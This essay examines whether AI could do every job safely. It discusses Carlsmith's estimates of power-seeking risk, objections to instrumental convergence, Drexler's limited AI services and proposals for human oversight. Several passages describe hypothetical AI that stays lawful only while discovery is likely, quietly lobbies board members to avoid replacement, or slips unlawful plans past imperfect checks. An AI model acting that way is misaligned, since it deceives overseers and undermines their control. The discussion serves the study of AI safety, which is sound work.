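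He concentrates on systems with three properties. Advanced capability means they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Agentic planning means they use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that model is good enough to represent how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. Stockfish plans, but its model covers only the chessboard, so it lacks strategic awareness. The factory system would need strategic awareness, because it has to understand what a permit, a budget or a court order enables it to do.

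His argument has six premises. He gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so the running product is his probability that all the premises up to that point are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
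| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. But anyone asking about AI that can do every job already assumes that such AI exists, and in the basic income scenario employers want it. The first two premises can therefore be taken as true, and Carlsmith's estimates for the other four give 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0988, or about 10%. A 10% chance of a catastrophe this large is alarming, but far from a certainty.

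The basic income scenario requires AI to harm nobody, though, so it fails more easily than civilisation does. If the systems exist and are in demand, the probability that their power-seeking does at least a trillion dollars' worth of damage is 0.40 × 0.65, or 26%. The probability that people permanently lose power is 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40, or 10.4%. So on Carlsmith's figures, people recover in more than half of the futures where power-seeking does this much damage.

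The systems he considers also need to excel only at some tasks that bring power, not at every job. He says his estimate would be higher for more advanced systems. The fifth premise also becomes more plausible where AI already holds most jobs, because fewer people would be in a position to stop a system that had seized some power. So the 10% is better read as a starting point than as his forecast for a fully automated economy.

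In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the individual premises. Even if he had become certain of the first two, his old figures for the other four would give only 9.9%, so he must have raised at least one of those four or his small allowance for catastrophes that do not fit the six premises. If the first two premises still multiplied to 52% and the whole increase came from the last four, the chance of catastrophe, given that such systems exist and are in demand, would be above 19%.

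Carlsmith warns against relying on his numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. For Carlsmith's last four premises to give 90%, each would need a probability of about 97.4%. He gives the third and fifth 40% each, so the disagreement is mostly about how hard it is to build systems that stay within limits and whether people could contain the failures.

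### Objections from philosophers

Some philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence is strong enough for the conclusions Bostrom drew from it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) uses decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to work out what an agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He does find that such an agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance. It would also be biased towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom conjectured.

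A bias is much weaker than a drive, and it can favour peace as well as conflict. Trying to overthrow human authority would leave a great deal to chance unless the AI systems were sure to win, so a dislike of chance would keep a weak system obedient but might lead a very strong one to remove whatever could still interfere with it. Critics can fairly reply that they worry about very strong systems. They can also say that a modest bias matters if companies build many systems and one successful attempt is enough. But they then need to show how strong the bias is in trained systems, whose desires nobody picks at random.

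Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the ends it has, but does not require it to keep those ends. If they are right, a system could let its developers retrain it without acting irrationally. That would remove one argument that resistance is inevitable, though a system might still resist. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions whether power "promotes" most goals. He argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what promoting a goal consists in, and disputes that the existing accounts support a version of instrumental convergence that would make AI dangerous. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable. A second billion dollars may then do nothing to promote the goal of building a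 factory that needs only half a billion.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how the standard argument uses the word "intelligence". As they reconstruct it, the argument's first premise is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They find that the first premise requires general intelligence, whereas the second requires instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given ends. The conclusion does not follow if the word changes meaning between the premises, and they argue that if it keeps one meaning, at least one premise is false.

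If the factory system had purely instrumental intelligence, it would look for ways to open the factory and never ask whether the factory was worth opening. But a system able to outwit every government would have to be able to think about almost anything, and it is hard to see why it couldn't examine its own goal too. If it examined a bad goal, it might give that goal up.

An AI might also examine its goal and keep it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. More intelligence would make it better at losing, and learning what people mean by "good" would give it no reason to start winning. He also points out that intelligent and strategic people have committed atrocities. The argument from jobs requires only that an AI be good enough at finding ways to achieve its goals that it could overcome people. Generals and negotiators use that skill against opponents who can reflect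 on their own goals. The argument therefore requires only one meaning of "intelligence", and the charge that the word is ambiguous does not refute it.

A related criticism is stronger. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses writers on AI risk of defending the claim that intelligence and hostile goals can go together, then arguing as if they probably would. Carlsmith accepts the distinction and notes that intelligence and goals could be strongly correlated in practice even if every combination is possible. Müller and Cannon still accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

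### Working towards a goal within limits

The most familiar agents that run long projects are human employees. A good manager will work for years to open a factory and get round many obstacles without ever thinking of seizing power she wasn't given. She does want some power, such as a budget, staff and the right to sign contracts, but only as much as the project needs. Pursuing an assigned goal, even through a month of setbacks, requires only limited power that somebody has granted.

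Carlsmith replies that people's restraint depends partly on their circumstances. Most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars, but most will not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the effort is great and success unlikely. Laws and the presence of others of similar ability also restrain employees, and many have moral objections to taking what is not theirs. An AI system much more capable than the people around it would face weaker external checks, so its restraint would depend more on its own moral objections.

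Suppose that lawful methods give the system a 95% chance of opening the factory on time, and that secretly altering the land registry would raise this to 97% if nobody found out. If there is a 10% chance of discovery, and discovery would end the project, the secret method succeeds only 0.90 × 0.97, or about 87%, of the time. A system that cares only about the factory will then obey the law. If the chance of discovery is 1%, the secret method succeeds 96% of the time and becomes the better plan. The two methods are equally likely to succeed when the chance of discovery is about 2%. This system would therefore look like a model employee under good supervision, but its behaviour would change as supervision weakened, even though its goal stayed the same. Carlsmith expects some misaligned systems to behave well long after companies put them to use, because seizing power is not yet worth the risk.

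A system whose target includes the limits has no such switching point. If it aims to open the factory lawfully, within budget and only while head office wants it, a factory built on a forged title is a failure, however small the chance of discovery. A review posted beneath Soares's essay similarly argues that an AI system could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, as people can, and could put integrity first whenever the two conflicted. Such a system would still be goal-directed in Soares's sense, so skill at long projects does not logically entail a drive for unlimited power.

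A drive of that kind also requires a particular kind of goal. It could arise if the goal has no upper limit, such as making as much profit as possible for ever, or if the system values every small increase in certainty that the factory will stay open. In both cases, more power always helps a little. The goal must also include nothing that outweighs the benefit of taking more power. MIRI expects such dangerous goals because it thinks present training methods shape behaviour without reliably determining the aims behind it. For example, a system that developers have punished for visible rule-breaking may have learned to respect the rules, or only to avoid being seen breaking them.

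Carlsmith is less certain. He thinks selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might do much to prevent it. But he also finds it a "delicate dance" to build a system that pursues a faulty goal, understands that power would help, and consistently chooses not to seek it. Neither view follows from the nature of long projects. Which is right depends on what a system learns in training. A record of successfully opened factories is poor evidence about that, since systems with and without the limits would both have produced it. A better test would be to cancel a project halfway, or to leave a forbidden shortcut open where the system looks unlikely to be caught, provided it does not recognise the test.

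## Whether many limited systems could do all the work

The refrigerator company could also open its factory without giving the whole project to one AI system. One system could propose sites, another could check land titles and a third could forecast costs, and each would stop once it delivered its result. None would spend years pursuing the factory, so none would have a reason to resist if the company cancelled it. If companies could divide every job in the economy like this, full automation would not need the general, goal-directed agent that the critics fear.

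The American engineer Eric Drexler (2019) gives the fullest account of this possibility in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He proposes "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to a single artificial mind. Each service performs a bounded task, delivering a particular result with limited resources and in a limited time. His favourite example is translation, where the task ends once the system has produced the translated text. A better translator would know more history, psychology and chemistry, and might eventually know more than any human. But training it for quality and efficiency would push it to use all this knowledge on the text, because any other computation would be wasted. Drexler concludes that even superhuman knowledge of the world need not lead to strategic behaviour.

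### New services for new jobs

An economy keeps producing new tasks that no existing service can perform. Byrnes's definition of general AI requires a system that can learn such tasks by itself. Drexler replies that developing a service is also a task, which other services can perform. Suppose a new kind of heat pump comes onto the market. One service collects repair records, another designs the training for a repair model, a third runs the training and a fourth tests the result. The resulting model can repair heat pumps but did not develop itself, and the services that developed it cannot repair anything. The economy as a whole can acquire any skill, although no single service can. Drexler says that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" plays the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

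AI research consists of tasks too, so services could speed up the development of better services. Drexler accepts that AI could quickly reach a superhuman level this way, but he denies that this requires a system that rewrites itself. Developers today stop training a model before they sell it, which leaves time to test it. They can also test each part of a larger product separately and have independent systems check one another's work.

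This makes general agents unnecessary, but Drexler thinks people will probably build them anyway unless someone actively prevents it, because so many want to. He also finds no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he admits that criminals and dictators could use services. A service that does what its customer asks doesn't protect anyone from a bad customer, so his proposal addresses the risk of AI systems seeking power for themselves but does little to stop people from seizing it.

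### Why AI systems might not want anything

Services would be no safer than agents if each had aims of its own. Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (November 2025, revised and renamed *The Resource Frame* in January 2026) argues that such aims do not come with intelligence. Evolution selects whole organisms, and every living animal descends from animals that survived long enough to reproduce. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to reduce its errors on a set of tasks, and this measure does not reward the model for continuing to exist. Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals. Dairy cattle give far more milk than their wild ancestors did but depend on people for care.

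In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry similarly distinguishes the fixed drives of evolved creatures from the narrow targets of digital systems. He says a language model does nothing until someone asks it something. That describes a chatbot better than an agent assigned a month-long project.

MIRI's case for instrumental goals, however, requires only a lasting goal, not an evolved instinct. *The Resource Frame* accepts this reasoning but stresses that it applies only if the system actually pursues such a goal and doesn't merely reason about one. The essay concedes that this could happen in several ways. Language models learn from texts by and about people who value their own lives and seek power, and may imitate them. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, can produce goal-directed behaviour. And a company could set a system to maximise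 profit. Drexler considers these risks easier to deal with than an inborn drive, since developers can change the training, the design or the assignment. That is plausible, but the essay offers no measurement of how easily developers can remove a pattern that a model has learned.

Selection could also return through the market, because companies keep and copy the AI systems that do well. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich examine a version of this worry from AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Drexler agrees that there is selection but expects it to favour systems that please people. He fears the results of that too, citing social media algorithms, which did what companies selected them to do and still caused addiction and polarisation.

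*The Resource Frame* claims that people who say capable AI must be dangerous have to show it for every possible design, while Drexler needs only one design that stays under control. He is right if "must" means logical necessity. But a critic who thinks catastrophe is practically unavoidable, or just very probable, can accept that a safe design exists and still expect companies to build something else. To answer that critic, Drexler has to show that the limited systems remain safe when a company combines them, and that the company can still compete.

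### A chief executive in four parts

Carlsmith describes how a company could automate its chief executive's long-term planning with several systems instead of one artificial executive. One system predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings. A second generates plans that the first predicts will earn a lot. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical. A fourth breaks the chosen plan into smaller tasks and assigns them to further systems.

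None of the four systems is trying to make the company rich by lawful means. The first only makes forecasts, and the second only writes proposals. Yet the company connected them for this purpose, and Carlsmith concludes that together they form a system that plans towards that goal and understands its strategic situation. His definition of planning supports the conclusion, because it sets no limit on the number of parts and requires only that treating a system as a planner predicts its behaviour. If a rival cuts its prices, an observer can predict that the four systems will respond with a plan to protect earnings, so the combination is an agent even though no single part is.

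Such an agent could even resist replacement. Suppose the board considers returning to a human chief executive. The second system proposes, among many other plans, a quiet campaign to win over three board members. The first correctly forecasts that earnings would be higher if the campaign succeeded. Neither system has a stake in the outcome, and only the legal and ethical check could now stop the campaign. An instrumental goal can therefore arise from the way a company connects its systems, even if Drexler is right about each system separately. Drexler himself warns in his report that services working together could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

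The check provides less protection when the other parts search harder. Suppose the second system generates 1,000 plans, and the 100 that would earn the most are unlawful. If the check has a 95% chance of catching each unlawful plan, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. If any get through, the company will adopt one of them because they rank highest. With two checks whose mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one getting through falls to about 22%, and with three to about 1%. But three copies of one model, all with the same blind spots, would be no better than a single check.

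*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's summary of his recent essays, relies on this kind of independence. He wants competing systems to write plans, other systems to criticise them, and people to choose among them. He argues that systems in opposed roles would find it hard to collude, so a company could trust the result without trusting every system. The arithmetic supports this argument only if the critics really differ from one another and from the planners.

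He would also replace the company's unlimited objective, long-term earnings, with a limited one, such as "Open the factory by June for 200 million dollars." Earnings can always be higher, but the planning systems have nothing more to gain once the factory is open. A company that divided the work but kept the unlimited objective would be following only half of his advice.

Another advantage of dividing the work is that people can read the plans the systems pass to one another. In a single agent, the plan may exist only as patterns of numbers inside the model. A commentary on *the open agency model*, Drexler's name for such a divided organisation, objects that a readable plan is not enough and that developers should also examine what happens inside the systems. A written plan may leave out part of what its author expects it to achieve.

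Drexler expects large projects, such as building a factory, to use this structure anyway. He argues that merging planning, decisions, management and auditing into one opaque process would have major drawbacks and only appear simpler. But he adds that copies of one very capable general model could fill all these roles. The limits would then apply to each copy's authority and resources, not its abilities. No copy would have to combine the skills of a general, a hacker and a negotiator, but each might have them all. If a copy exceeded its permissions, it would be as dangerous as the single agent it replaced.

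### Proposals that would leave some work undone

Drexler's services could in principle do every job, but other proposals give up part of full automation for the sake of safety. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) identifies three properties that become dangerous in combination: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). Aguirre would allow AI systems to have some of these properties, but not all three at a high level. He wants governments to cap the computation used to train and run AI, and to make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three.

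Which jobs remain for people depends on which property a developer gives up. A highly capable general system without autonomy could draft a hospital's plans, but somebody would have to approve them and start the work. If developers gave up generality, each trade could have its own excellent machine, and people would handle the work that belonged to no single trade. A system that was autonomous and general but only moderately intelligent might clean hotel rooms and carry luggage, which would put the hotel's cleaners out of work before its manager.

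Aguirre doesn't regard the remaining jobs as a defect. He writes that the combination of all three properties is also what would let digital systems replace people wholesale. He therefore rejects the first condition of the basic income scenario to avoid the danger. He would let developers combine limited tools into larger systems as long as people oversee them. His rule has to cover these larger systems too, because four tools that each satisfied it could together have all three properties, as in the example of the four-part chief executive.

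Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and his co-authors go further and propose an AI that would explain the world without acting in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this a Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that could account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions, with an explicit measure of its uncertainty. The system could help human researchers and warn them when an agent's proposed action looked dangerous.

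A Scientist AI would leave most jobs undone, including many in science. It could estimate which of two drugs is more likely to work, but somebody else would have to make the drug and give it to patients. Nurses, builders and sales staff would keep their jobs unless employers used other machines. People would be tempted to connect the Scientist AI to such machines. If a program repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to succeed, and then carries out that action, the Scientist AI becomes part of an agent. Carlsmith adds that even answering questions may involve planning, since a very sophisticated system could give better answers by choosing which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

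### The commercial case for agents

A company that leaves work for people to do may lose to one that doesn't. The best-known version of this objection is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Branwen says that "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want". Branwen argues, for instance, that people would rather arrive without driving than get good directions, and that investors can't profit from advice about which share to buy if it goes out of date in microseconds. Branwen allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

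His examples show more about autonomy than about general agents. A self-driving car takes its passenger to the destination without the passenger having to drive. It plans, but it lacks what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, so a limited system can give this customer everything he asks for. Investors are a harder case, because "make money" sets no limit on the means or the amount. Drexler himself says that agents built to maximise money would present particularly difficult problems.

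Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), writing for Mechanize, make a similar argument in *The future of AI is already written*. A company can give a cleaner better equipment, such as a vacuum or a robotic arm, but every room still needs a person in it. Or it can build a robot that does the whole job, and a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with no workers. The difference grows as machines improve. If a cleaner must still do 5% of the work, equipment can raise each cleaner's output at most twentyfold. At 1%, the limit is a hundredfold, and at zero, labour no longer limits output.

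This is a good argument that companies will try to remove people from the work, but it gives little reason to think the replacement has to be a general agent. A robot that cleans a room and then stops is the kind of service Drexler has in mind. Generality matters if rooms are full of surprises. A cleaning robot may come across broken glass, a sleeping baby or a scrap of paper with a telephone number on it, and a company might find one versatile robot cheaper than many specialised ones.

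Carlsmith gives a more technical reason to expect general agents. Many useful tasks, perhaps most, come with little training data, so the most efficient way to automate them may be to train a broadly capable agent and then adapt it to each task. Drexler sketches an answer even for the extreme case where the only powerful developer of AI is an opaque system that nobody trusts. Researchers could return to earlier saved versions and have diverse systems compete to produce the most compact program that can learn a range of tasks, from translation to spacecraft design. Selecting for compactness would remove knowledge of the world that the program doesn't need for learning, leaving it no basis for a dangerous plan. Nobody has shown that this would work at that level of capability.

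Carlsmith treats the question as open. He lists reasons why companies might prefer systems that aren't agents, including the benefits of specialisation and the dangers of agents. But he gives most weight to how useful agents would be. He would find it substantially reassuring if agents turned out to have no special advantage for the work people want done.

People who fear full automation and people who welcome it largely agree about the commercial pressure toward it. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring medical cures and great abundance. Aguirre expects it to end human control, but he too describes companies racing to capture a share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by replacing workers. They disagree about whether governments can resist the pressure.

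### Nuclear weapons, encryption and cloning

Barnett and colleagues think that governments can only delay the outcome. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which people can block for a time but can't stop from reaching the valley floor. Much of their evidence is about inventions that people made independently of each other. In 1886 an American and a Frenchman each discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium, and on 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone. The Aztecs, who had developed separately from Europe for over 10,000 years, also had irrigation, tax officials and a standing army. These examples suggest that inventions tend to appear once people can make them. They don't show whether a society can decline to use an invention, because nobody seriously tried to stop aluminium or the telephone.

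Nuclear weapons are a better test. Barnett and colleagues choose them because nothing else has comparable power, and note that many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to prevent it. But only nine states have them today, though many more have the wealth and scientists to build them, and South Africa dismantled the few it made. This record suggests that somebody will build a very powerful technology, but that most countries may refrain. For AI, that could be a bad combination, because a few dangerous systems might be enough for a catastrophe, while the basic income scenario requires machines to take over work throughout the economy.

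Encryption fits the claim of inevitability well. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which gave the government a way to read messages. According to Barnett and colleagues, these efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Like encryption software, a trained AI model is a file that people can copy. But training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and Aguirre thinks governments could enforce limits through the handful of companies that make them. AI may therefore be easier to control before a model exists than after someone releases or steals it.

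Human cloning is the awkward case for Mechanize's claim, since almost everyone has refrained from it. Barnett and colleagues reply that it has been feasible for only about one generation, and that clones would take decades or centuries to give a country any real advantage. They attribute restraint over nuclear power to the availability of coal, oil and gas. Both explanations are reasonable, but together they narrow the claim to technologies that bring quick, overwhelming advantages and have no good substitute. Drexler disputes that AI agents belong in that class, because he believes that AI services can substitute for them.

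They also concede that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. A delay of twenty years would not refute them, but it could make a great difference to safety. Drexler's hopes depend on people building defences before a hostile agent arrives. He points out that Bostrom's "cognitive superpowers" are relative, since an agent has one only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of the world combined. If governments and companies already had superhuman services for finding software flaws and planning defences, a hostile agent might be extremely capable and still have no superpower. But competition gives them a reason to spend the money on something else.

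### Evidence from AI products

In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler looked back at his report after the rise of large language models, which are trained mainly on text. He thought his abstract model still fitted well, although language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* goes further and says that systems with many components have become dominant, and that products the industry calls "agentic" mostly organise work on particular tasks.

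Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, also expect advanced AI to be plural and social rather than one huge mind. In 2026 the company Noeri, quoted by the newsletter writer Jack Clark, said it wants many small, specialised systems. It claims of its own work that a small model directing a team of others can outperform the leading models. Noeri also wants its systems to keep learning after release, which would remove the separation between development and use that makes Drexler's services easier to test.

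A product with many parts is weak evidence for Drexler if every part is a copy of the same general model. Anthropic's roughly 30,000 internal agents had separate assignments but ran on general models. They fit his later view, in which the systems' authority is limited, but they do not show that a collection of systems with narrow abilities could do the same work.

A fairer test would replace the general model in each role with the narrowest one that can fill it, then compare cost and quality. If the narrow team did as well on projects as long and unpredictable as opening a factory, the commercial argument for general agents would be much weaker. If it failed whenever a problem fell between two specialities, that would seriously weaken the case in Drexler's original report, though his later proposal to divide authority among general models might still be viable.

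Evidence could also come from the steps at which a person must approve a plan. Carlsmith expects pressure to remove these steps as AI gets faster and waiting for people slows it down more. He also notes that a human step may make no difference if it doesn't meaningfully constrain the system. Drexler expects good human decisions to be worth waiting for when the stakes are high. Companies' records could show how often reviewers reject or change a plan, and whether companies that drop the review gain customers or have more costly failures.

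## Whether people can keep the work of control

People will perhaps keep the job of checking a machine's plans before it carries them out. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed whole economies but remained tools that people control. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of checking. If they are right, AI will not do every job, because the more work machines do, the more work there is in directing them.

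### Ability, power and slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's ability from its power, meaning its capacity to change its surroundings. A program might draw up better railway timetables than any person, but it could not move a train until a railway company connected it to the signals. They also deny that biology fixes what people can do. People have become more capable by making tools, and AI is another tool, so the fair comparison is between AI and trained people with good tools. They think there are few real tasks in which AI could leave such people as far behind as it has in chess. They predict that it will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters for control because a supervisor could not control a machine that could talk them into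 anything.

They also expect adoption to be slow. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt, and each stage takes time. Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, points out that a lawyer's job is not answering bar exam questions, so a model that passes the exam is still far from replacing a lawyer. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill. One example in the essay is a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the software company Epic sold to hospitals. It did well in the company's own tests but missed about two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of the signs it relied on was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the hospital learned nothing new from it.

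Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as machines take over more tasks, people will spend more of their time specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. Instead of filling prescriptions, a hospital pharmacist might decide which ones the machine may fill alone, examine unusual cases and take responsibility for mistakes. During the Industrial Revolution, many people who had done physical labor similarly went on to operate and monitor machines. Narayanan and Kapoor think employers will often want this oversight because poorly controlled AI would make too many expensive mistakes.

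*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, restates the position that AI does good or harm when people put it to use, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the system, where improving its design can't remove them. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it, because the obstacles are institutional. The guide therefore predicts slow effects even if AI improves very fast, and it doesn't count a disappointing new model as evidence for this view or a breakthrough as evidence against it. On safety, it claims that controlling AI without first solving alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

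Narayanan and Kapoor add that a reader can accept their economic argument and reject the one about safety, or the reverse. Slow adoption gives people time to build good controls, but the controls may not work on systems that can do every job. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's and say they do not know what comes after it. A future in which machines do nearly everything may belong to that later period. They call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, so the jobs in oversight depend partly on whether institutions insist on them.

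*AI is not normal technology*, a critical 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan seems to allow that AI could make most of the decisions now made by a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. When machines replaced physical labor, people could still sell their mental work, and the post asks what work will be left once machines do that too. One possible answer is that control depends more on authority than on intelligence. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive who is much cleverer than they are, but they need to know when to do it and need somebody to carry out the dismissal.

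### Three economic reasons for work to remain

David Autor and Neil Thompson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explain how partial automation can make the remaining human work more or less valuable. Their paper *Beyond Job Displacement* compares two kinds of American clerk whose routine work computers took over. Software did the simpler parts of an accounting clerk's job, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do what remained, so over about forty years employment fell by 32% while wages rose by 39%. For inventory clerks, computers took over the hard parts, such as tracking stock and working out prices, and left the counting and shelving. Almost anyone could now do the job, so employment rose by 175% and wages fell by 13%.

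AI could strengthen or weaken human control, depending on which parts of the work it takes over. If it does an auditor's routine checks and leaves her the suspicious cases, auditors become fewer, better paid and harder to fool. If it also investigates the suspicious cases and she only signs the report, anyone can replace her. A human auditor would remain in both cases, but she would provide much protection only in the first.

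Autor and Thompson also point out that technology creates work nobody foresaw. About 60% of American employment in 2018 was in specialities that did not exist in 1940. New jobs might include guiding AI systems, interpreting their results for a particular purpose, and deciding which problems they should solve and which values they should serve. But a partnership with machines may not last. For a short time, teams of people and computers played better chess and Go than either could alone, until the programs improved and human help became useless. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still be working in 2030, but less sure about 2040 and 2050. They also take seriously a scenario in which human labour loses all its scarcity value.

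A different mechanism keeps people at work in the model of Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI could do every kind of work if it had enough computing power. The amount done of any kind of work is then

X = L + Q/α

where L is the work people do, Q is the computing power assigned to it, and α is the computing power needed to match one unit of human work. Because computing power is limited, using it for one thing means giving up another. Suppose that replacing a hotel host for an hour takes computing power that could earn 40 dollars elsewhere. If a person will do the job for 25 dollars, the hotel keeps the person, even though a machine could do it. As computing power grows, however, such a worker's pay can never rise above the cost of replacing her.

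Restrepo divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Growth requires bottleneck work, so as the economy expands, either people or machines must do more of it or its value rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows. If trade grows tenfold at a port where human inspectors must examine every container, and the number of inspectors stays the same, ships queue outside the harbour and each inspector's time becomes enormously valuable, until somebody uses machines for the inspections. Busking at the port is supplementary, because trade can grow without more buskers. Restrepo proves that in his model AI eventually takes on all bottleneck work, possibly alongside people, while some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

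Fortune reported this as an argument that most human work will escape automation because it is not important enough. Restrepo himself calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. He lists decision making, national security and policing among the possible bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts and judicial work may be supplementary. If he is right, the market will tend to give AI the jobs that carry power and leave people with many of those that don't, though judging may be an exception.

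He stresses that these examples are only illustrative, and his model assumes a competitive economy that always maximises output. It therefore describes what employers would do if nothing stopped them, not what voters might forbid. An economy where people keep jobs because they are cheaper than machines is also not fully automated. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) think full automation could be a long way off. They cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision can already perform, people would in many cases remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

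The last reason for work to remain, which does not depend on cost, is that customers sometimes want the worker to be human. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement spectators pay to see. A machine that ran 100 metres in five seconds would not put sprinters out of work. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) extends this to work closer to government. He imagines Peruvians who want AI that preserves their way of life. They would ask for human envoys to listen to their concerns and reassure them, whether or not AI could do it better. He also expects people to insist on arguing for themselves about which institutions have legitimate authority, even if AI systems are better at debating it.

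A preference for human workers could protect the jobs of judges and ministers, because many people would refuse to accept a prison sentence or a declaration of war from a machine. But it best protects the visible part of a job. A defendant who sees a judge read out the sentence can't tell whether a person or a machine decided it.

### Five roles missing from "all jobs"

Descriptions of a future without work usually mention drivers, programmers and nurses, but seldom who would vote, judge, command forces, audit accounts or own companies.

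| Role | What a person in it can do | How the role could become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | Replace a government | Machines fill every office that must carry out the result |
| Judge | Stop the state or a company from acting unlawfully | The judge signs rulings that AI has drafted |
| Commander | Refuse to use force | Targets arrive faster than anyone can examine them |
| Auditor | Reveal that the accounts are false | The auditor compares one machine's report with another's |
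| Owner | Dismiss managers and decide what a company is for | The owner always votes as an AI adviser suggests |

Voting and owning shares are not paid jobs, so people would keep both roles even if every paid job were automated. But automating every paid job would include the work of judges, commanders and auditors.

Two hypothetical countries each have ten million adults. In the first, AI does all paid work. In the second, the law reserves 100,000 posts for people, who serve as judges, officers and auditors. Machines produce nearly everything in both countries, and at least 99% of adults live on a basic income. If the president of the second country gives the army a criminal order to arrest the opposition, human officers can refuse, human judges can order the prisoners' release, and human auditors can publish who paid for the operation. In the first country, everything depends on how the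 machines respond. Voters there can still elect a new president, but they would depend on machines to remove an old one who refused to leave.

The basic income scenario requires AI to stay under human authority, which people must exercise through their actions. If every paid job is automated, the remaining ways to exercise it are voting and ownership, which have an effect only if machines carry out the results. A scenario with 99% automation is therefore easier to defend than one with 100%, and it loses almost no output if the jobs reserved for people are few and do not slow the rest of the economy.

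Reserving the posts would not remove all the danger. It would deny AI access to an army, but AI would still be able to command one if it gained access. The 100,000 officeholders would also be a danger themselves. Today a would-be dictator needs the cooperation of millions of soldiers, officials and workers, but in the second country he would have far fewer people to win over. The reserved posts protect everyone else only if their holders are numerous, independent of one another and answerable to the public.

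### The cost of waiting for people

Because people are slow, reserving approval for them becomes more expensive as the machines around them speed up. If an economy grows by 10% a year and the number of human approvers stays the same, each approver is responsible for about twice as much output after seven years and about 117 times as much after fifty. In Restrepo's terms, the law would have created a bottleneck, and the profit from abolishing it would grow every year. The pressure that moves companies from tools to agents would also lead them to remove the approver.

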